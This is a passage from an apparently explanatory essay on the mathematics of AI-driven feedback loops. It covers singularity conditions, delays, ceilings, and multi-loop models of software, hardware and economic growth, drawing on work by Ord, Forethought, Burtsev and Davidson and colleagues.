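They may mean that the growth rate falls towards zero, which happens when E is below 1. The level of the technology still rises without limit. In the example with E = 0.7, growth has fallen to about 3% a year after a century, but A is by then about 10,000 times its starting value. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this kind can never stop A growing, however severe they are. He regards this as a byproduct of the simple equation, not a discovery about technology.

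They may instead mean that the level itself approaches a ceiling. That needs an extra term in the equation, which is usually written dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), where M is the ceiling. If M is 100, the proportional growth rate is almost k when A is 1, half of k when A is 50, and zero when A is 100. A ceiling is compatible with any initial value of E, so even a loop that is running away now could eventually level off.

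The third meaning concerns the effects of a single improvement. Suppose that engineers make training 1% more efficient, and that the benefit to research eventually brings another 0.6%, which brings another 0.36%, and so on. Engineers call the fraction that comes back each time the loop gain. With a gain of 0.6, the total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The original 1% improvement grows to 2.5% in total. Its echoes die away, but the technology can keep advancing because engineers can make new improvements, each worth 2.5 times what it would be without the loop. If the gain were 1.2, each echo would be larger than the last and the total would grow without limit.

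### What a loop below the threshold can do

These echoes allow a loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself to make steady progress much faster. Let L now be the number of human researchers, growing at a rate n, and let AI multiply their effort by A^f. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ(L × A^f)^λ A^(1−β)

The growth rate of A is then δL^λ A^(λf−β). For it to stay constant, the push from the growing workforce, λn, has to cancel the drag from the rising level of A, which is (β − λf) times the growth rate. So the steady growth rate is

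g = λn/(β − λf)

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, with a human workforce that grows by 10% a year. Without any help from AI, f is 0 and steady growth is 0.06/0.5 = 12% a year. If a 1% rise in A adds 0.5% to research effort, f is 0.5 and steady growth is 0.06/0.2 = 30% a year. The loop multiplies growth by 2.5 even though E is only 0.8. The multiplier is the same as before because the loop gain, λf/β, is again 0.6.

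The multiplier gets very large near the threshold. With f = 0.7, steady growth is 75% a year, and with f = 0.8 it is 300%. At about f = 0.83, E reaches 1 and growth no longer has a steady rate.

It can take a long time to get there, though. If f went from 0 to 0.5 overnight, growth would rise from 12% to only 16% after ten years and 21% after twenty, because A has to build up before it can add much to research. Growth would accelerate throughout those years, even with E below 1, because the workforce was growing. If the workforce stopped growing, n would be 0 and growth would eventually fade to zero. A rising growth rate alone therefore doesn't show that a loop is above the threshold.

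The formula also covers fully automated research, with f = 1 and n as the growth rate of compute. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, r is about 0.67, so the loop can't run away. But if compute grows by 60% a year, A settles at a growth rate of 0.3/0.25 = 120% a year, compared with 40% without the feedback.

In Burtsev's simulations, a weak feedback loop speeds up progress even when outside inputs don't grow. His capability scale runs from 0 today to a ceiling of 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, the model reaches these milestones in 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback, it reaches them in 21.35 and 74.13 years, although the reproduction number never rises above about 0.18, far below the threshold. The later milestone moves by much more than the earlier one because the benefit of the feedback accumulates over time. These aren't forecasts, since Burtsev picked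 the positions of the milestones for illustration and chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys.

Even growth that is fading can be fast for a while. In one Forethought scenario, full automation shortens the first doubling of AI software to one month, and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings improve the software roughly 30-fold in under a year. Forethought very roughly estimated in 2025 that the best AI systems were improving by a similar amount each year, including the gains from better chips and higher spending. With r = 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the model would reach its singularity in less than three months.

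For someone worried about the first year after automation, the starting speed could therefore matter as much as whether r is above or below the threshold.

### Why steady growth is a knife-edge

If outside inputs don't grow, A can grow exponentially for ever only when E is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge, because the slightest change in E eventually leads to fading growth or a singularity. In the AI case, λ would have to equal β, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Romer's equation is also a knife-edge case, because β = 0 with a fixed number of researchers makes E exactly 1.

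Some processes have a reason for their exponent to be exactly 1. Bacteria with plenty of food each divide at the same rate however many there are, so twice as many bacteria produce twice as many new ones. Research doesn't look much like this, since one researcher's discovery changes what is left for the others to find. Ord also objects that the knife-edge argument assumes a power law and treats its exponent as if it were drawn at random. The true relationship might have a different form, perhaps one that gives super-exponential growth without a singularity.

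Fading, steady and runaway growth are also hard to tell apart over an observable period when E is close to 1. If growth starts at 50% a year, then after ten years it is 48% with E = 0.99 and 53% with E = 1.01. Anyone measuring a real technology would call both exponential, although the second reaches a singularity 200 years after the start.

When inputs grow, growth can be steady without this coincidence. Any loop below the threshold has a constant growth rate, λn/(β − λf), and returns to that rate after a disturbance. For example, if A grows faster than this for a few years, research gets harder more quickly than effort rises, and growth slows again. In Jones's model, the steady growth in transistor numbers is an example of such a loop. Decades of exponential progress are therefore not evidence that E is close to 1.

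Forethought suggests that growth might also stay near the edge because people hold it there. If progress seemed too fast, governments and companies could add restrictions, then lift them if it seemed too slow, much as many governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model with fixed values of λ and β could not predict this.

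## Adding delays and limits

The power-law equation assumes that an improvement helps research as soon as someone makes it, and that there is always another improvement to find. Under those assumptions, any loop whose E stays fixed above 1 ends in a singularity. But a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new system before that system can do any research, and every technology probably has some limit. Delays and limits both change how an accelerating loop behaves, and a delay alone can rule out a singularity.

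### A wider test for a singularity

Even without delays, the power law is only one possible relationship between a technology and its rate of improvement. Ord replaces it with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. If A is rising by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the times for all the gains between the starting level A₀ and infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

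If this integral is finite, A has a singularity at time t*; otherwise A remains finite at all times. For f(A) = kA^E, the integral is finite exactly when E is above 1, the same threshold as before.

If dA/dt = A log A, using the natural logarithm, the growth rate is log A, which rises without bound as A rises. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is A₀^(e^t), which is doubly exponential growth, meaning that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. A squares itself every 0.69 years, so if it starts at 10, it reaches 100 after 0.69 years, 10,000 after 1.39 years and 100 million after 2.08 years.

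The elasticity of this loop is 1 + 1/log A, which falls from 1.43 when A is 10 to 1.05 when A is 100 million, but never reaches 1. An E above 1 at every level therefore guarantees a rising growth rate, but not a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't show whether a process has a singularity, because that depends on its behaviour at levels nobody has reached.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this equation, since he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the case is narrow, because replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 brings the singularity back, and replacing the factor A with A^0.99 eventually makes growth slower than exponential.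 Ord says it would be little more than an interesting footnote if delays didn't make this kind of growth much more likely.

### Counting the rounds

Suppose that improvements come in separate rounds, and let A_n be the level after n rounds. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose f(A) = A², A starts at 1, and each round lasts six months. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity after six months. When growth happens in rounds, A is only 2 by then. It then grows to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after three years, about 11 trillion. This growth is super-exponential, but it can't become singular, because only six rounds fit into three years and each adds a finite amount. A steeper f would give bigger numbers, but they would still be finite.

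Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends on the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once round the loop and increase research ability. We can't use the doubling time instead, because it can become much shorter than the generation time. In the sixth round of the example, A doubles nearly 22 times, or about once every eight days, but the generation time is still six months.

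If T_n is the generation time of the nth round, Ord's theorem says that A has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time
- the improvements have an infinite sum, so that those rounds carry A past every level.

The standard example goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's version, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on:

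2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Speed doubles each round without an upper limit, so the model reaches infinity after four years. The speed-up doesn't have to be exponential for this to happen. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, in which case the rounds take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit.

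Solomonoff's own calculation was continuous and included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with a research community of normal size, and proportionally faster as AI enlarges that community. If yearly spending would buy, at starting prices, as much AI as the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. For the middle case, he thought a hundredfold gain within the 11 years was very likely.

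Ord's two conditions are independent, so exceeding one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. For example, one loop might multiply A by 2^A each round, with round n lasting 1/n years, while another adds only 1/n to A in round n, which lasts 1/n^1.01 years. If both start at A = 1, then after about two years the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3. Yet only the second has a singularity, after about a century. Whether an equation has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast A grows in the years we care about.

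### A fixed delay in a continuous model

We can also put the delay into a continuous equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) does this for Jones's equation with fully automated research. The number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of the systems already deployed, which is A as it stood D years ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on A today:

dA/dt = (constant) × A(t − D)^λ × A(t)^(1−β)

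The paper proves that any fixed delay removes the singularity, however large r = λ/β is. With a delay of six months, all the AI labour for the next six months comes from algorithms that researchers have already found. That amount of labour is finite, so the progress it produces is finite too, and the same is true of the six months after that.

Growth can still be extreme. If r is above 1, the exponent of A eventually grows by a factor of r with each delay. With r = 1.2 and a six-month delay, an A of 10^5 becomes roughly 10^6 after six months, 10^7.2 after a year and 10^8.6 after 18 months.

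Burtsev also includes a delay, τ (tau), and asks how fast a small lead in capability grows. The answer depends on the reproduction number R = χa/σ, and on research throughput, which we can measure as vσ, where v is the current speed of progress and σ is how quickly progress gets harder. For R just above 1, the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

With R = 1.05, vσ = 1 and a delay of half a year, the lead grows at a rate of 0.033 per year and takes about 21 years to double. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold would therefore be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

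Higher throughput helps only up to a point. Solving Burtsev's equation with R = 1.5 gives these yearly growth rates for a small lead:

| Research throughput, vσ | No delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |

With a delay, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, which here is 0.81 a year. When research is almost instantaneous, only the delay takes time, so the lead is multiplied by R once per delay, which is 1.5 times every six months or 2.25 times a year. More effort cannot raise this limit, so to go faster the laboratory has to shorten the delay or raise R.

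### Ceilings

Super-exponential growth can run into a ceiling, M, just as exponential growth can, and Ord models it with the same kind of damping. A simple version is

dA/dt = kA^E × (1 − A/M)

The growth rate then peaks when A reaches (E − 1)/E of the ceiling, which is a third of the ceiling when E = 1.5 but only 9% when E = 1.1. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, the growth rate peaks at about 12 times its initial value when E is 1.5, but only about 1.4 times when E is 1.1. A distant ceiling might therefore start to slow a loop that is barely above the threshold before the loop has accelerated much.

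Burtsev models the limit as a research frontier, X, the most that the current research paradigm can deliver. Progress gets harder at the rate σ = β/(X − x), where x is capability on a logarithmic scale and β, a parameter specific to this model, sets the shape of the frontier. With β = 2 and X = 1, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 at nine-tenths of the way. R has σ in its denominator, so R must eventually fall below 1 as σ grows, and a self-amplifying period always ends.

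It can still have lasting effects. In Burtsev's weakest self-amplifying scenario, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before human-level AI, but the model reaches its superintelligence milestone after about 25 years, compared with 96 without feedback. In the strongest scenario, that milestone comes less than half a year after human-level AI. Burtsev's X is not a final limit on intelligence, because a new architecture or theory could push the frontier outwards and start another burst.

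Nobody knows how high the real ceiling is, or what would set it. Ord lists several candidates, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the training data. He objects to discussions that assume an explosion would end in perfect reasoning, since it might stall far below that. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the ceiling to be only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research. It argues that training those systems will probably take far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for better algorithms. This argument concerns how efficiently a machine could learn what people learn, and is weaker evidence of how much better than people a machine could get. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the distance to the limits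 of software as a separate parameter of their simulation.

### Floors on generation time

Ord considers a minimum generation time particularly likely, because some steps will always take a certain amount of time. If generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes linear when each one adds the same amount and exponential when each one adds the same percentage.

For example, suppose each round improves A by 20%, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. With no floor on the length of a round, all the rounds together take 120 months, so the singularity comes after ten years. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach this floor after a little over nine years, when A is about 80 times its starting level. At ten years, A is about 400 times its starting level, and it then grows nearly ninefold a year.

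Adding a ceiling gives the sequence that Ord finds plausible:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so growth looks super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches its ceiling and growth fades, so that the whole curve turns out to be an S.

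These limits don't make the process safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

### How long real cycles take

The loops in AI development have very different generation times. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns most of its abilities, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds.

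Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a training run for a leading model took about three months, and that the gap between one frontier model and the next was one to two years. Post-training, which refines a model after pretraining, was much shorter then, but Forethought saw signs that it was becoming longer and more important. Burtsev uses delays of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 year in different scenarios, chosen as plausible values rather than measured.

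A training run is also only part of a cycle. Afterwards, people have to test the model and use it to find something that improves the next one. Three months was therefore closer to a minimum than an average for any loop that needs a newly trained model. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatically checked answers.

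Very short loops don't easily avoid this. Ord expects that an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will quickly run out of improvements if the model inside stays the same.

### Does retraining block an explosion?

A common objection to a software-only explosion is that if every new generation needs a training run of several months, progress can't keep accelerating, however clever the AI researchers are.

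In a paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson answer that AI developers could improve some systems without retraining them, through better scaffolds, better prompts and short bursts of fine-tuning. Developers could also shorten training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for instance, a laboratory could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. The length of a run is partly an economic choice, and faster progress gives developers more reason to finish early. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it.

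Forethought's separate note on retraining, which is labelled as rough, estimates the size of the delay. Its median assumption is that software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, training also has to take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency, for a total of six. The total elasticity E therefore falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, and the singularity in the equation is 20% further off. The effect is larger when the loop is stronger. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

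The note's spreadsheet model gives much longer delays. It starts with software that doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With an initial run of 30 days | With an initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two estimates differ because the 20% figure assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while in the spreadsheet full automation arrives when runs are still long. Retraining therefore matters most if automation comes suddenly. The note leaves out gains from running models more efficiently and from better post-training, which could make progress faster than either estimate implies.

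Ord's theorem shows that the loop can reach infinity only if training times keep falling towards zero. Cutting a run from 100 days to one day takes a hundredfold gain in efficiency that could otherwise have gone into a better model. It also requires spreading the work over enough chips, and the note includes the caveat that retraining could slow progress much more if this isn't possible. Eth and Davidson argue persuasively that retraining wouldn't stop acceleration at the start, but their argument no longer holds once runs can't get any shorter. From then on the loop can't become singular, though it could still be very fast.

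### When a continuous model is good enough

Modellers who ignore delays can argue that every feedback loop has them and that they often don't matter. Ord's example is the howl of a microphone picking up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps, about one every tenth of a second, but a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. AI research might look smooth too, because laboratories start looking for the next improvement before one training run finishes.

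Overlap smooths out the steps but leaves the delay. A factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. The delayed version of Jones's equation is smooth, and it still has no singularity.

Very fast loops are a better reason to use a continuous model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* notes that its proof doesn't cover systems with an additional channel that feeds back instantly, and changes to scaffolds feed back almost instantly. But in a power-law model, the instant channel would have to be strong enough to run away on its own, because over any period shorter than the delay, the slower loop only supplies an input that is already fixed. If Ord is right that scaffold improvements soon run out, they aren't strong enough.

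The delay matters more when A grows more during one cycle. In the earlier example with E = 1.1, A started out growing at 50% a year and reached infinity after 20 years. With a half-year delay, the systems doing the research would at first be 78% as efficient as the newest algorithms allow, so the continuous model, which has no delay, would be only slightly too fast. By year 18, A is growing at 500% a year in the continuous model, and systems half a year old would be only about 11% as efficient as the newest algorithms allow. The continuous model is therefore a reasonable approximation for the first decade, but not for the last few years before its singularity.

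In a sudden software explosion, the delay may matter from the start. If software doubles every month and a training run takes 100 days, the algorithms improve about tenfold before the run finishes.

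## Joining several loops

The one-loop model of AI research kept the stock of chips fixed. Ord justifies this by assuming that compute would grow much more slowly than software efficiency. But AI can help design better chips, and revenue from AI can buy more of them. Each of these effects creates another loop, and loops that would fade on their own can accelerate when they feed each other.

### Two technologies that help each other

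Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field of research can make research in other fields more productive. With only two technologies, software (A_S) and hardware (A_H), the equations are

dA_S/dt = (constant) × A_S^(1−β_S) × A_H^(φ_S)

dA_H/dt = (constant) × A_H^(1−β_H) × A_S^(φ_H)

Each β is the diminishing-returns parameter from Jones's equation. The new parameters, φ_S and φ_H (phi), are the spillovers. φ_S measures how much hardware improvements help software research, and φ_H measures how much software improvements help hardware research. For instance, faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software lets engineers simulate more chip designs.

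Take β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and both spillovers equal to 0.5. Without the spillovers, both technologies would fade, since E would be 0 for software and 0.8 for hardware. To see what happens when we join them, we can put the elasticities in a table, which mathematicians call a matrix:

| | 1% better software | 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of software improvements rises by | 1 − β_S = 0% | φ_S = 0.5% |
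| Flow of hardware improvements rises by | φ_H = 0.5% | 1 − β_H = 0.8% |

With a single stock, we only had to check whether a 1% rise in the stock raised the flow by more than 1%. With two stocks, the answer depends on how much each one rises. Suppose software improves by 1% and hardware by 2.08%. The flow of software improvements then rises by 0.5 × 2.08 = 1.04%, and the flow of hardware improvements by 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.08 = 2.16%. Each flow has risen 1.04 times as much as its own stock, so both growth rates have gone up. This common multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and we can use it in the same way we used E for one loop.

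We can find the condition for acceleration without computing the eigenvalue. Let g_S and g_H be the two growth rates. Better hardware pushes software's growth rate up by φ_S × g_H a year, in proportional terms, while diminishing returns pull it down by β_S × g_S. So software speeds up if hardware is growing more than β_S/φ_S = 2 times as fast as software. By the same reasoning, hardware speeds up if it is growing less than φ_H/β_H = 2.5 times as fast as software. Both can speed up together because there is room between 2 and 2.5. In general, there is room if β_S/φ_S is less than φ_H/β_H, or

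β_S × β_H < φ_S × φ_H

In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.25. If both spillovers were 0.4, their product would be only 0.16, the eigenvalue would be 0.97, and growth would fade.

When an eigenvalue is just above 1, an explosion can still be decades away. If hardware initially grows at 35% a year, like the transistor counts in Jones's example, and software at 16%, the model takes about 86 years to reach its singularity.

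### Why the loops add up

When AI does the research, one source of spillovers between software and hardware is the supply of AI labour. This equals software efficiency × hardware performance × the number of machines, so better software and better chips both provide more AI labour, which can be used for research in either field.

Let f be the share of research that AI does, in the sense that 1% more AI labour brings f% more research effort. To keep the algebra short, set λ = 1. Each technology now helps its own research as well as the other's, so β − f replaces β in the condition above, and f replaces φ:

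(β_S − f_S)(β_H − f_H) < f_S × f_H

Multiplying out and dividing by β_S × β_H leaves

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

With full automation, f is 1 and each term is the return to research, r. This is why Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds up the r of every loop and checks whether the total exceeds 1. Two loops with r = 0.6 would each fade alone, but their total is 1.2.

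### The economic loop

For most of history, population growth closed the economic loop. A larger population found more ways to improve farming, and better farming fed more people. In Forethought's figures, the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That loop has since broken, because richer families now tend to have fewer children. A country that doubles its output can pay its researchers more, but its population doesn't double as a result.

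It can, however, buy twice as many machines. Whether this leads to lasting growth depends on how much of the work the machines can do. If 1% more machines raise output by 0.3%, investment also rises by only 0.3%, and growth fades unless technology or the workforce keeps improving. If machines can do all the work, doubling their number doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines. The economy can then grow exponentially without new ideas, and any technological progress makes growth accelerate. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

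80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives rough dollar figures for this loop. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner can spend the profit on more chips. These earnings would probably fall as hundreds of millions of AI workers competed with each other. The loop can run on smaller margins, but it requires output to keep rising with the number of machines and investors to keep putting a similar share of that output into chips.

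### Checking the thresholds by hand

Davidson and colleagues' general condition for explosive growth is that the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix, with capital included as another stock, exceeds 1. In a simplified economy, we can write this condition as a sum and check their results by hand.

Suppose that AI labour is growing at a rate G, with a fixed number of human workers.

1. Software research effort grows at f_S × G, which sustains software growth of f_S × G/β_S.
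2. Hardware likewise grows at f_H × G/β_H.
3. If AI does a share f_Y of the work of producing goods, output grows at f_Y × G. General research, meaning everything except software and hardware, adds another f_G × G/β_G by raising productivity.
4. If a fixed share of output goes into machines, their number grows as fast as output.

The growth rates of software, hardware and the number of machines together make up the growth of AI labour. If they add up to more than G, growth accelerates. Dividing by G gives

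f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + f_G/β_G > 1

Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. Jones's figures for transistors also imply a β of about 0.2 for hardware. If AI does the same share f of everything, the sum is f × (1 + 5 + 1 + 0.32) = 7.32f.

| Where AI does a share f of the work | Sum that must exceed 1 | Threshold by hand | Threshold in the paper |
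|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 16.7% | 17% |
| Everywhere, including production | 7.32f | 13.7% | 13% |

The small gap in the last row could come from how the economy uses capital. For example, if a third of output came from ordinary capital such as buildings, the hand calculation would give 13.4%.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. A share of 20% means that, with the same human researchers, each doubling of AI labour raises research effort by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), however many times it has already doubled. This is not the same as AI helping with a fifth of the work. Davidson and colleagues also consider tasks that hold each other back, and find that these bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

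Barely crossing a threshold doesn't change much at first, either. If AI did 25% of hardware research and nothing else, E would be 1.05, and after ten years hardware growth would have risen only from 35% to 42% a year.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all of the software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

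The sum for this case is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 1.32, well above 1. But software alone contributes exactly 1, the threshold at which growth is steady. In the simplified equations, software's growth rate is then proportional to the amount of compute, so it accelerates only if compute keeps growing.

The 5% in other sectors weakens the loop. For AI to double the research effort going into hardware, AI labour has to grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. This is possible in the model because software can improve without limit. If software could improve only 10,000-fold, it would raise hardware research effort by at most 58%. The singularity therefore depends on software gains far larger than any observed so far, although software could still improve enormously within six years.

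### What the results rest on

The three thresholds depend mostly on the estimate for hardware, which supplies 5 of the 7.32 in the sum. Forethought's note starts from the same figure, an r of about 5, but points out that this counts all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, automating it gives an r of only 3, equivalent to a β of about 0.33. Here is how the hand-calculated thresholds change:

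| β for hardware | Hardware research only | Software and hardware research | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.33 | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 30% |

The third row is a much more pessimistic case, in which hardware research is no easier than software research. AI would then have to do half of the research in both fields, though less than a third of all work if it also helped produce goods and machines.

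The six-year simulation is less sensitive to hardware. Even with a β of 1 for hardware, its sum is 1.12. It is much more sensitive to software. If the β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would fall to 0.98 and growth would eventually fade. Doubts about the low thresholds are therefore best checked first against the evidence on chips, and doubts about the simulation against the evidence on algorithms.

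A chip factory takes years to build, and a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. These lags don't change the sum, so they don't change whether growth would eventually accelerate. But under Ord's condition, the model can have a singularity only if the time round the loop keeps shrinking towards zero. With a β of 1, software can't run away on its own, so any fixed lag in the hardware and economic loops removes the singularity from the simplified model. If the β for software were below 1, fully automated software research could run away without new chips, and only its own delays would matter.

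Growth can still be very fast without the singularity. Suppose software initially grows at 100% a year, and compute doubles every year because of orders that companies have already placed. Software's growth rate then also doubles every year, and after three years software is about 24,000 times as efficient, compared with 20 times if compute were fixed. While it lasted, this acceleration would be as dramatic as a self-sustaining one, but it isn't self-sustaining because investors funded it before the loop had any effect.

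Burtsev treats construction as a limit on which systems a company can run. In one set of scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and capacity grows at 25% a year. If the software for human-level AI arrives when the world has eight times the compute that AI needs, capacity stays ahead and superintelligence follows about 12 years later. If the world has only twice the compute needed, the wait works out at about 16 years. With three-quarters of the compute needed, even human-level AI is delayed by about a year while more data centres are built. Burtsev chose all these inputs for illustration.

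The model may also understate what AI could do, since it counts only gains in efficiency, and Ord regards such models as a kind of lower bound. It could err in the other direction too, because its fixed investment share doesn't allow for a government limiting data centre construction or investors losing confidence.

### The same loops inside one company

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI capability and revenue. Their version adds up three channels:

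- the core loop, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms
- revenue that pays for training compute and data, which make the next model more capable directly
- revenue that pays for research compute, both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

We can extend the earlier three-node diagram to see how these loops combine. Its core loop had a strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Suppose that a 1% rise in capability, measured as exp(ECI), raises a company's revenue by 0.05% (about 5% per ECI point), and that 1% more research compute raises the flow of algorithmic improvements by 0.3%. Both numbers are invented. The elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is 6.5, the same as for algorithmic efficiency.

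The second channel then contributes 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.33, and the third contributes 0.05 × 6.5 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.14. The total is 1.02, just above the threshold, and all three channels are needed to reach it.

Through the second channel, a company could in principle accelerate without better algorithms, by selling AI, buying more training compute with the money, and selling the better AI that results. This works only if its spending on compute keeps pace with revenue and revenue keeps responding to capability. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

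### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Forethought, in a note it describes as rough, estimates the probability that each of three loops would sustain acceleration once AI had fully automated the work. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so Forethought says the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

| Loop | What AI does | Estimated r | Chance that it accelerates alone |
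|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes better algorithms and other software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the tools to make them | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips and factories, with robots | Above 1 | About 80% |

After reducing its estimate of r for chip technology from 5 to 3 to account for inputs other than human thinking, Forethought roughly doubles it, to about 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more of them. It then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements will have gone, and lowers it again because experts think the current way of making chips is close to its physical limits. A probability of 65% seems modest, since the loop would fade only if the estimate of r were several times too high. It makes more sense if Forethought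 thinks the past may be a poor guide to chips near those limits.

The chip production loop requires the fewest assumptions about research. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r below 1, but Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

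Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% for all three loops together. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's estimates are lower because the loops share some weaknesses. For example, if extra intelligence did not help much with research, all three would be weaker. This dependence also makes both extremes, very fast acceleration and no acceleration, more likely.

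The loop that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate also requires the most construction. Software could respond within months, but new chip designs have to wait for manufacturing, and new factories take years to build. Adding the slower loops therefore raises the chance of eventual acceleration more than it raises the chance of acceleration in the first year or two.

### Several laboratories

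The same mathematics applies to laboratories that read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so that an improvement at one can speed up research at the rest. Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix with a row for each laboratory. The entries in each row measure how much further progress an improvement produces, relative to how quickly that laboratory's research gets harder.

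Three laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and another 0.25 from each of the other two. If all three make a 1% improvement, each gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1%, so the group is above the threshold of 1 even though each laboratory on its own is well below it. If the laboratories became more secretive and the 0.25 fell to 0.15, the total would be 0.9 and the effects of the improvement would die away.

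Burtsev compares three arrangements, measuring time from today to the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence:

| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, with the leader exactly at the threshold | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open exchange, with every laboratory below the threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
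| Competing blocs, each below the threshold | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

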